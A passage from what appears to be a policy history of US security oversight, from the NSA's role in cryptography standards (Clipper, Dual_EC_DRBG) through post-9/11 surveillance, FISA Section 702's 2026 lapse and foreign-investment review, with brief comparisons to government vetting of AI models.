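Meanwhile, President Reagan had widened the NSA's role in civilian government. His 1984 directive, NSDD-145, made the NSA's director responsible for reviewing and approving security standards for government computer systems, including those that held "sensitive but not classified" information. Congress reversed much of this in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The Act gave responsibility for unclassified systems to the civilian standards agency, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and required it to draw on the NSA's guidelines "where appropriate". NIST recertified DES in 1988.

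The two agencies then signed a memorandum of understanding in 1989. Abernathy (1992), in *The NSA Papers*, published its text along with the NSA's written answers to his questions. In the memorandum, NIST promised to ask for the NSA's help on all matters involving cryptographic algorithms. A working group with three members from each agency would review new security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. Neither agency could act until the dispute was resolved.

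Critics said that this gave the NSA back the power that Congress had taken away. The NSA replied that it had no veto, and NIST's director testified that he had never referred a dispute to the White House. Even without a referral, though, the NSA could hold up a proposal just by disagreeing, and NIST might drop an idea before any formal dispute arose. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that staff negotiations could delay, change or stop a standard without the notice or oversight that the law required. Officials at the NSA and NIST disagreed.

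The first big test was a standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent an electronic document. ACM (1994) recounts that NIST proposed an algorithm designed by the NSA in 1991 without first inviting proposals from the public. Researchers objected that its 512-bit key offered only marginal security. The NSA replied that it was willing to rely on the standard itself, having approved it for signing some classified data. NIST still changed the standard to allow keys of up to 1,024 bits. The public could improve the standard because NIST had published the algorithm, even though the NSA had designed it in private.

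### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The Justice Department feared that such phones would defeat lawful wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The chip would encrypt calls with a strong, classified NSA algorithm, but the government would keep a way to decode them.

Each chip had its own permanent key. The manufacturer would split a copy of it and deposit one half with NIST and the other with the Treasury. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary 80-bit key for that conversation. Each chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent one and sent the result, together with information identifying the chip, at the start of the call. Officials with legal authority to tap the line could use that information to obtain both halves of the chip's key and decode the conversation.

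Dividing the key made casual abuse harder, but both halves stayed within the executive branch. The Justice Department's procedures gave people no enforceable rights if officials obtained their keys improperly, and a breach of the procedures would not make the evidence inadmissible. NIST adopted the standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments it received were against the proposal.

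The NSA let a small group of outside experts study the secret algorithm briefly, and they found it strong. Then Matthew Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, discovered how to send false key information that the receiving chip would accept but officials couldn't use. His method suited email better than the secure phones of the time. Few customers wanted phones whose encryption keys the government held, and Clipper never came into wide use.

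The FBI's worry about encryption was reasonable, since agents cannot understand a call they cannot decode, but its evidence of actual harm was weaker. In 1994 Director Louis Freeh reported 91 recent court orders for surveillance that police agencies had been unable to carry out fully. At least 59 of those orders involved cellular phones or features such as call forwarding, not encryption.

### Export limits and code as speech

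Export licensing was the government's most effective tool. In the mid-1990s, exporters of most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed a munitions licence from the State Department, and the NSA advised on the applications. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all.

The NSA told Abernathy that it approved over 90% of the applications the State Department referred to it, and that it knew of no American company that the export rules had stopped from using encryption in the United States. Both statements may be true, but the approval rate doesn't show how many products companies weakened before applying or never submitted. A software company that wanted to sell one version worldwide also had a reason to give its American customers the weaker encryption allowed for export.

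The government could also use export law to keep foreign scientists out of conferences. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. Chinese delegates, who were already on their way, could attend only under conditions. All foreign participants had to promise not to pass unpublished information to anyone from the Eastern bloc. Less than a month earlier, Commerce had told Congress that the harm from publicly available technical data was probably minor.

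Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the encryption rules in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. His lawyer, Cohn, argued that the rules also covered algorithms, "the very building blocks of mathematics and computer science". In April 1996 a federal judge held that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's but still required licences, and Bernstein challenged that requirement too.

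In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards for applicants, such as firm deadlines and judicial review. The panel said it was not treating all software as speech, and it left open whether the machine-readable code that computers run counts as speech.

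That September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is no longer binding precedent. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people publish most encryption source code online after notifying officials. The case returned to the lower court, which dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

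Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said that the government could regulate what code does if the rules served a substantial interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test. *Junger* is the firmer precedent because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, but it protects developers less than that opinion did.

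### A random number generator with a possible back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. Someone who can predict the numbers may be able to reconstruct the keys without breaking the cipher. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating random numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed and promoted.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to multiply a point by a number but extremely hard to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the resulting point's first coordinate. It gets its next secret number by multiplying P by s and taking the first coordinate of that point.

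Whoever chose the points might know a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take some output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. The output would look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who didn't know d.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of planting a back door, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a secret effort to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The reports pointed to Dual_EC_DRBG. The Associated Press reported in *NSA has long role as top US locksmith, lock-picker*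 (2013) that NIST was reviewing the standard and trying to reassure the public. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million under a contract that made the method the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

No one has publicly proved that the NSA kept the number d. But the agency never showed that it had chosen the points in a way that ruled this out, and with the leaked documents the circumstantial case is strong. In 1992 the agency had told Abernathy that deliberately weakening codes for government use would betray its own mission, yet Dual_EC_DRBG was part of a federal standard. Others can also exploit a back door. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper Networks found that intruders had altered its software. Researchers showed that the intruders had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of the generator, probably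 with one whose secret they knew.

NIST told people to stop using the method in September 2013, removed it from its draft standard in April 2014 and published the final version without it in 2015. Outside experts advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's proposals for itself. NIST later adopted a written policy on openness in developing standards, but the law still requires it to consult the NSA.

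In these years the NSA helped to secure public networks while also promoting an insecure algorithm for them. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency's defensive branch had worked quietly since the 1990s to protect civilian communications, and notes that the agency supported looser export controls late in that decade.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

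The NSA's two jobs also conflict in AI, since its director now decides which models count as covered frontier models. Its experts may find dangerous flaws that a developer has missed, much as they strengthened DES, but outsiders may again be unable to tell whether the agency is also keeping a weakness secret so that it can exploit it.

The voluntary review of cryptography papers is a weaker parallel to the vetting of AI models. Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusual case, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that thoroughly understood the subject. Frontier AI also has only a few developers, and the NSA understands hacking very well. But Wallerstein also pointed out that few papers would really interfere with the NSA's work. If every new generation of models is better at hacking, difficult cases could become common. The professors were also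 free to ignore the NSA's advice and publish, while a company that depends on federal contracts and export permission has more to lose by ignoring it.

*Bernstein* and *Junger* offer AI developers limited help, because both courts considered programs that people write and read. A model's weights look more like machine code, whose protection as speech the *Bernstein* panel left undecided. The Justice Department's distinction between licensing and later punishment may be more useful to lawmakers, since it doesn't depend on deciding exactly how much of a model is speech.

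Unlike published ciphers, many AI models run only on their developers' servers and can be withdrawn after release, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. This makes a mistaken release easier to correct, which weakens the argument for holding a hosted model back beforehand. But a government order to withdraw one also takes effect almost at once, before a court is likely to hear the case. Models whose weights anyone can download are much more like published ciphers.

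Strong encryption mainly deprived the government of information, and Inman worried about losses that would build up over years, whereas an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws could help many attackers within days. His preference for caution in doubtful cases is therefore more persuasive for AI than it was for a radio scrambler.

Caution also creates security risks, however. Landau recalls that in 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain using information from unencrypted calls to and from the Agriculture Department. Keeping a capable model from the people who defend hospitals or banks could likewise leave those institutions exposed. Outsiders could study Dual_EC_DRBG and publish the flaw they found because NIST had published the whole method, but independent researchers have no similar way to check the classified test for AI models.

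## Surveillance and watchlists after September 11, 2001 to 2026

In early 2000 the CIA learned that one al-Qaeda associate held an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't have either man added to the government's watchlists until August 2001, and in September both helped hijack a plane. Many in Congress concluded that limits placed on the agencies in the 1970s had kept them from sharing what they knew. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it easier for the FBI to obtain records and pass on intelligence. President Bush also secretly let the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that the 1978 surveillance law required.

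Congress and the courts later brought much of this work under legal rules. They also left a much fuller record of how the safeguards performed than exists for the Cold War.

### A court that heard one side

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court created by the 1978 law, to order the release of business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the government persuaded the court that this covered the records of nearly every phone call Americans made. The government argued that analysts could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole set. The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The court renewed its approval about every 90 days.

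The judges allowed an analyst to look up a number only with reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then examine that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each phone had 100 contacts, one search could reach a million numbers.

In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central protection had "never functioned effectively". By then the court had spent almost three years approving a programme that didn't work as the government had described. For several months Walton made the NSA get the court's approval for each search, and the court then let the agency choose its own searches again.

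No judge on the court wrote an opinion explaining why the programme was lawful until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it. Before the leaks, outsiders had little chance to challenge it. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had monitored them. The leaked phone records order named a company, so its customers could show that their records were being collected and sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and that the government's reading of the word "relevant" was "unprecedented and unwarranted".

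Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later. It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA could request records connected with a particular suspect from the companies. The act also created a panel of outside advocates whom the court should normally consult on new or significant legal questions, and required the government to review the court's important opinions for publication.

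The replacement phone records programme cost about $100 million and only twice gave the FBI information it didn't already have, according to a 2020 report by PCLOB, the independent privacy board. The NSA suspended the programme in 2019, and the legal power for it expired in March 2020.

Reforms to the court itself have had more effect. In 2018 its outside advocates proposed that FBI staff explain in writing why they were searching for information about an American, and the FBI's rules later required this. In January 2025 the court refused to approve a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause. The next month it would not approve new rules for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking until the NSA and CIA strengthened the protections for Americans. Neither decision became public until months later.

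### FBI searches for Americans

Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, let the government order American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Once a year, the court reviewed the kinds of intelligence the agencies wanted and their rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it. It didn't approve individual targets. In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

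The agencies couldn't target Americans under this power, but they collected what Americans wrote to the targets. Staff at four agencies could then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address. Searches by the FBI have caused the most trouble, although it received data on only about 3% of the targets in 2025.

An FBI search had to be for intelligence or, until 2024, for evidence of ordinary crime. It also had to rest on specific facts and avoid retrieving unnecessary information. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recounts in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) that department lawyers began finding many more improper searches in about 2016. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. It saw a "serious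 risk of unwarranted intrusion" into the communications of many Americans.

The FBI responded by requiring staff to give a reason before reading results about an American, but it let them choose the reason from a menu. The violations continued, with staff improperly searching for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

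Some of these searches were accidental, because the FBI's software searched the Section 702 data unless the user remembered to exclude it. Its designers had worried about missing a threat. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an inspector general's finding that the FBI's lawyers and their Justice Department overseers disagreed over when a search was legally proper, and that poor communication delayed reports of violations to the court.

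In mid-2021 the FBI changed its software so that users had to choose to include Section 702 data. The number of searches then fell sharply:

| Year ending in November | All FBI searches about Americans | Unique search terms | New restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | about 3 million | Users must opt in; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 | Senior approval for politicians and journalists |
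| 2023 | not reported | 57,094 | Lawyers approve every batch; penalties for repeated errors |
| 2024 | not reported | 5,518 | A supervisor or lawyer approves every search about an American |
| 2025 | not reported | 7,413 | None of similar size |

The columns differ because ODNI changed its counting method in its report covering 2022. It used to count a term every time someone searched for it, but now counts each term once. Comparing 3.4 million with 57,094 therefore exaggerates the fall somewhat, though the number of unique terms still fell by about 98%.

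The 2021 total was also unusual because about 1.9 million of the searches came from a few large batches in which the FBI looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches about Americans. Ten of the terms might also be one person's phone numbers and email addresses. The figures therefore don't show how many Americans the FBI searched for.

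The fall after April 2024 is more clearly due to the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which required prior approval for almost every search about an American. The FBI allowed only its lawyers to give that approval. The Act also banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching had apparently stopped, and that most remaining violations were administrative errors such as typing mistakes.

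That is good evidence of improvement, but the inspector general had only a year of searches to study and relied on the Justice Department's lawyers to judge which were lawful. The report also describes a filtering tool in the FBI's main database that ran searches the Bureau didn't track, so the official counts may be too low. The Act required the department to audit every search about an American, but that obligation was due to end by April 20, 2026.

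Several officials worried that the FBI now searches too little and could miss a threat. The concern is reasonable, since a tired agent may skip a useful search to avoid the paperwork. The inspector general didn't investigate why the numbers had fallen, so nobody outside the Bureau can say how many of the searches agents no longer run would have been worthwhile. The other three agencies increased their use of search terms about Americans from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025, slightly more than the FBI used.

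### Inspectors general and internal offices

A national security letter lets the FBI demand a customer's records from a phone company, bank or credit agency without asking a judge. The company usually has to keep the demand secret. The FBI previously needed specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power, but the PATRIOT Act let it demand any records relevant to a national security investigation. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and 56,507 in 2004.

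Congress ordered an audit of the FBI's use of national security letters, and the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published it in March 2007. His staff read 77 investigation files in four field offices, containing 293 letters, a tiny part of the total. They found 22 possible legal violations that the FBI had not reported to its overseers. The FBI had reported only 26 for all the letters from 2003 to 2005. The files also held about 17% more letters than the FBI's database showed, so the FBI had given Congress figures that were too low.

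The audit's worst finding was that FBI staff had sent three phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", which asked for records at once and often promised that a subpoena would follow. In many cases there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. Fine attributed most of the problems in his audit to carelessness and poor training. The FBI banned the exigent letters and tightened its controls. In a 2010 follow-up, Fine reported that staff had also requested records by phone and on sticky notes, and had improperly obtained the phone records of American journalists.

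The FBI still uses national security letters heavily. ODNI reports about 8,900 to 11,200 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, containing roughly 29,000 to 37,000 requests.

In 2019 Fine's successor, Michael Horowitz, examined four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four. Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions, including the FBI's failure to mention that Page had given information to the CIA. An FBI lawyer had altered an email on that subject and later pleaded guilty. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation.

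He then checked whether the Page case was unusual. FBI policy requires agents to keep a file that supports every factual statement in a wiretap application. His auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices and asked for the files. The FBI could not find four of them. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, on average about 20 each and in one case about 65.

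By the final report in September 2021, the auditors had found more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in the 29 applications. The Justice Department counted 209 factual errors and judged four of them material. Most of the mistakes, such as a wrong date, probably wouldn't have changed a judge's decision. But the judges had no way to find the serious ones, because nobody in the courtroom represented the target. About 180 other applications, out of more than 7,000 since 2015, also had missing or incomplete files.

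In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), the law professor Shirin Sinnar studied national security investigations by inspectors general. She found that the best of them revealed secret practices in detail, identified violations and led agencies to tighten their rules. But these investigations rarely led to redress for the people whose rights the agencies had violated, and senior officials seldom faced consequences. Inspectors general also tended to avoid constitutional questions and to judge conduct by the agency's existing rules. The letters audit fits this pattern, because Fine ended the exigent letters but most of the customers never learned that the FBI had their records.

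Oversight also depends on whether officials cooperate. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined an interview for the inspector general's 2025 review of Section 702 searches. The inspector general decided not to try to compel one, mainly because Bongino had taken office near the end of the period under review.

Margo Schlanger ran the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and 2011. In *Offices of Goodness* (2014), she wrote about internal offices whose job is to protect a value that isn't the agency's main mission. Such an office usually can't veto anything and gains influence by reading drafts early, attending meetings and being useful. Colleagues stop inviting staff who object too often, but staff who always agree achieve nothing. Schlanger thought that outside allies and formal powers, such as a right to review decisions or a duty to report to Congress,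 helped.

*Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2015) described a further problem at the NSA, which employed hundreds of people to make sure that staff followed the rules but very few to ask whether it should do something that the rules allowed. After Walton's rebuke in 2009, for example, the agency worked hard to run the phone records programme correctly, but it did not appoint its first civil liberties and privacy officer until 2014.

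Internal oversight offices are also easy to weaken. The FBI created an audit office in 2020, partly in response to the improper searches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the audit office had made useful contributions despite consistently having more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would lose its separate status and its senior leader's post.

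### The privacy board

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks recommended a board to defend civil liberties across the executive branch. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 but put it inside the White House. White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report, and one member resigned in protest. In 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from the same party. It had no members from early 2008 until 2012. Its first full-time chairman started in May 2013, about a week before the first news stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks.

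The board's members had security clearances and could examine the phone records programme from the inside. Officials had told the public that the leaked surveillance programmes had helped against 54 terrorist plots or similar events. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme was illegal and should end. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with stronger privacy limits.

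The board couldn't order anything, but its report gave Congress and the public an informed judgement on claims the agencies had based on secret evidence. The board had more authority because it didn't reject every programme. In July 2014 it found that Section 702 was broadly lawful and valuable.

PCLOB reported on Section 702 again in September 2023. All five members thought the programme valuable and wanted Congress to renew it. The three Democratic appointees also wanted a judge to approve searches about Americans before staff could read the results, except in emergencies or when the person consented. They said the government had given them little evidence of what the FBI gained from nearly 5 million such searches between 2019 and 2022. The two Republican appointees favoured other reforms and argued that court approval would stop the FBI from connecting foreign plots to people in the United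 States. Because the board split along party lines, its report carried less weight with Congress than a unanimous one would have. The board lost most of its members in early 2025.

### The no-fly list

Before September 11, the government had a list of 16 people whom airlines could not carry. By 2016, according to the FBI, the no-fly list had about 81,000 names, fewer than 1,000 of them U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

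An agency nominates a person to the watchlist by sending identifying details and its reasons. The Terrorist Screening Center, which the FBI runs, decides whether there is "reasonable suspicion" that the person is involved in terrorism. For the no-fly list, it must also find that the person poses a threat, such as attacking an aircraft or being able to carry out a violent attack. No judge takes part in the decision, and most people learn that they are listed at the airport.

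In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 watchlist records that had already passed the centre's quality checks and found mistakes or inconsistencies in 38% of them. From that year, travellers could file complaints with the Department of Homeland Security, which passed possible matches to the centre for review. Each traveller then received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on any list.

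In January 2005, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to fly from San Francisco. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours, although she was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. The government let her fly home the next day but later revoked her visa, and she sued. After eight years of legal argument, much of it over secrecy, her case became the first about the no-fly list to reach trial. An FBI agent had misread a form that asked which lists she should *not* be on, and had ticked the boxes the wrong way round. He didn't learn of the mistake until lawyers questioned him in 2013. In January 2014 the judge ordered the government to correct its records and tell her that she was no longer on the list. The ruling applied only to her, but it showed that the redress letters could leave a clerical error uncorrected for years.

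In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen American citizens and permanent residents, some of them military veterans, challenged the No Fly List, arguing that they couldn't answer accusations they hadn't heard. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon agreed that the process violated their right to due process. As a result of the case, the government now tells citizens and permanent residents who have been denied boarding whether they are on the list. They can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and send a reply, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision.

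The summary can leave out the most important evidence, and there is no hearing. In 2019 an appeals court nevertheless held that the new process was adequate for the people still challenging it. The case still produced a workable compromise between full disclosure and complete silence. Before the judge's final order, the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they weren't on the list, which it had previously said it couldn't do safely.

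Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, said that FBI agents in Sudan told him in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List and offered to help remove him if he informed on his mosque. He refused and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he could now fly. It promised not to return him to the list based on the information it had at the time.

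In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government had not ended Yonas Fikre's lawsuit by taking him off the No Fly List. The government had not shown that it wouldn't list him again for doing the same things, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court didn't decide whether the listing had been lawful, and two justices stressed that the government need not reveal classified evidence to end such a case. The ruling makes it harder for an agency to avoid judgement by reversing itself once someone sues. The reasoning isn't specific to air travel, so it could also help a company that sues over restrictions on its AI model if officials lift them before a court can rule.

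### The agencies' case and the warrant dispute

The agencies have better evidence that Section 702 is useful than they had for bulk phone records. In 2014 PCLOB reviewed about 30 cases in which the programme had first led the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In the best-known case, in 2009, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when it saw a message from Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, asking about explosives. The FBI stopped him before he could bomb the New York subway.

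The agencies now stress other threats as well. Their fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* says the programme contributed to between 53% and 95% of the FBI's technical reporting on subjects including Russia, Iran, China and cyberattacks. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "roughly 65 percent" of the President's daily security briefing depended on it. Such percentages show that officials often use the information, but not how much difference it makes. They also mostly support the case for monitoring foreigners, which few members of Congress oppose.

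The dispute is over searches about Americans. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before each search. Without one, they argue, the FBI can read an American's private messages without the evidence it would need to wiretap that person. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) called a warrant based on probable cause the minimum acceptable reform. A warrant amendment failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212–212 tie.

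The agencies reply that a search collects nothing new and only helps staff find messages the government already holds lawfully. ODNI adds that searches can identify the victims of foreign hackers, or clear an innocent person who shares a terrorist suspect's name. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2023 that a warrant rule would amount to a "de facto ban". He said that agents usually lack probable cause at the start of an investigation, and that getting a judge's approval could take too long when a threat was moving quickly.

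A federal judge in New York rejected the first part of this reply in a ruling made public in January 2025, holding that a search is a separate intrusion and that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for a resident's messages without a warrant. She still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had relied on the law in good faith. Few defendants can raise the question. From 2023 to 2025, prosecutors notified no one of plans to use Section 702 evidence.

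Wray's point about probable cause is stronger, because agents often search to find out whether a suspicion has any basis. The workload argument has weakened as the number of searches has fallen, but it still has some force. The court issued between 278 and 352 individual surveillance orders a year from 2023 to 2025, while the FBI used 7,413 search terms in 2025. At least 786 of those terms were mainly meant to protect the person being searched for, whom the FBI could often ask for consent. About 3,900 were for people the FBI was already investigating, and it might have more evidence about them to show a judge. A rule that applied only when a search found something, with exceptions for emergencies and consent, would require far fewer applications. It would still block some early searches, and neither side has published figures showing how many of those turn out to matter.

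### Section 702 lapses

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, so Congress had to decide by April 20, 2026 whether to renew it again. Supporters pointed to the law's 56 changes to the programme, but Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop, "I don't think we know" what good they had done. The law also required more companies to help the government, including many with access to communications equipment, which worried privacy groups.

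President Trump wanted to renew the surveillance law for 18 months without changes. In the early hours of April 17, House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal with revisions and then Trump's version. Both failed, and about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the second, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*. Congress instead extended the law to April 30.

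On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) describes the bill's tougher criminal penalties and a new requirement that the FBI give written statements about searches for Americans. The bill contained no warrant requirement. The Senate didn't pass it, and Congress approved another extension, to June 12.

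Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyal supporter, as temporary director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported renewal said they wouldn't trust him with the programme. On June 11 another short extension failed in the House, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it, as Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported. Section 702 expired the next day. Less than a week later, Trump said he wouldn't approve a renewal unless Congress also passed an unrelated elections bill.

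The surveillance continued because, under the law's transition rules, court orders already in force remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the companies' duty to help and their protection from lawsuits also continue. In 2008 the court read similar rules for an earlier law in the same way, but nobody has yet tested the current arrangement in court. Goitein told Michigan Public (2026) that a company refusing to comply risked a fine of $250,000 a day. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, agreed that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could easily remove.

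The lapse has also weakened some safeguards. The same part of the law required a court order to target an American abroad, and Congress let that requirement expire along with Section 702. Lawmakers also had to debate renewal without seeing the court's latest opinion. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days, but the government apparently had not done so by June 22. Two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that the lapse might interrupt. Part of the surveillance would then rest on the President's own authority, as Bush's secret programme did at first.

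In November, after voters gave Democrats control of the next Congress, the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees pushed to renew the law before the new members arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them. The existing orders allow collection until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the agencies will generally need a separate probable-cause court order for each foreigner whose messages they want to collect from companies in the United States.

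## Security powers over technology companies, 2007 to 2025

While Congress argued over surveillance, the government was also gaining control over the business of technology companies. Officials could block a foreign investment, require a licence for an export, ban foreign software, or put a company on a list that barred Americans from investing in it. The government relied mostly on four powers, which differ greatly in how far a court can check them.

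| Power | Who decides | How long a restriction lasts | Can a court ask whether the decision was reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of foreign investment | A committee under the Treasury, then the President | Permanently, if the President blocks a deal | Not if the President made it |
| Export licensing | BIS, with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Until BIS lifts it | No |
| 2019 order on foreign communications technology | The Commerce Secretary | Until Commerce lifts it | Yes |
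| List of Chinese military companies | The Defense Secretary | Until the Pentagon removes the name | Yes |

### Foreign investment

President Ford set up the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) in 1975. In 1988 Congress gave the President the power to block foreign takeovers, and in 2007 it wrote the committee into statute. The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee, and its members include the heads of several other departments.

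The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States at first dealt mostly with obvious cases. *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions* (Eichensehr and Hwang 2023) dates its first review to 1987, when the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy an American chipmaker. The paper cites a 2009 article that counted 37 in-depth reviews among more than 1,800 filings. The committee now reviews hundreds of deals a year. In 2018 Congress extended its authority beyond foreign takeovers to smaller foreign stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to property near sensitive sites. One Chinese company had to sell the dating app Grindr.

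A company can notify the committee of a deal, and since 2018 it sometimes must. The committee can also open a case itself, even after the deal has closed. It has 45 days for a first review (30 before 2018) and normally another 45 for an investigation, and it can impose conditions during this process. If it wants to stop the deal, it asks the President, who has 15 days to decide. To block the deal, he must find "credible evidence" that the foreign owner "might take action that threatens to impair the national security", and that other laws would not deal with the threat adequately. Under the statute, his actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review".

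The committee doesn't confirm whether it is reviewing a deal. Companies probably welcome some of this secrecy, since their filings contain business plans. But the secrecy also makes the committee hard to predict, and a JPMorgan banker called the committee "the ultimate regulatory bazooka". Until 2014, a company could lose a deal without learning why.

### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls moved one site at the Navy's request, but the new location was still inside the restricted airspace. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

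Ralls notified the committee in June, answered its questions and gave a presentation. In July the committee ordered Ralls to stop building, without explaining the threat. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects within 90 days and remove whatever it had installed.

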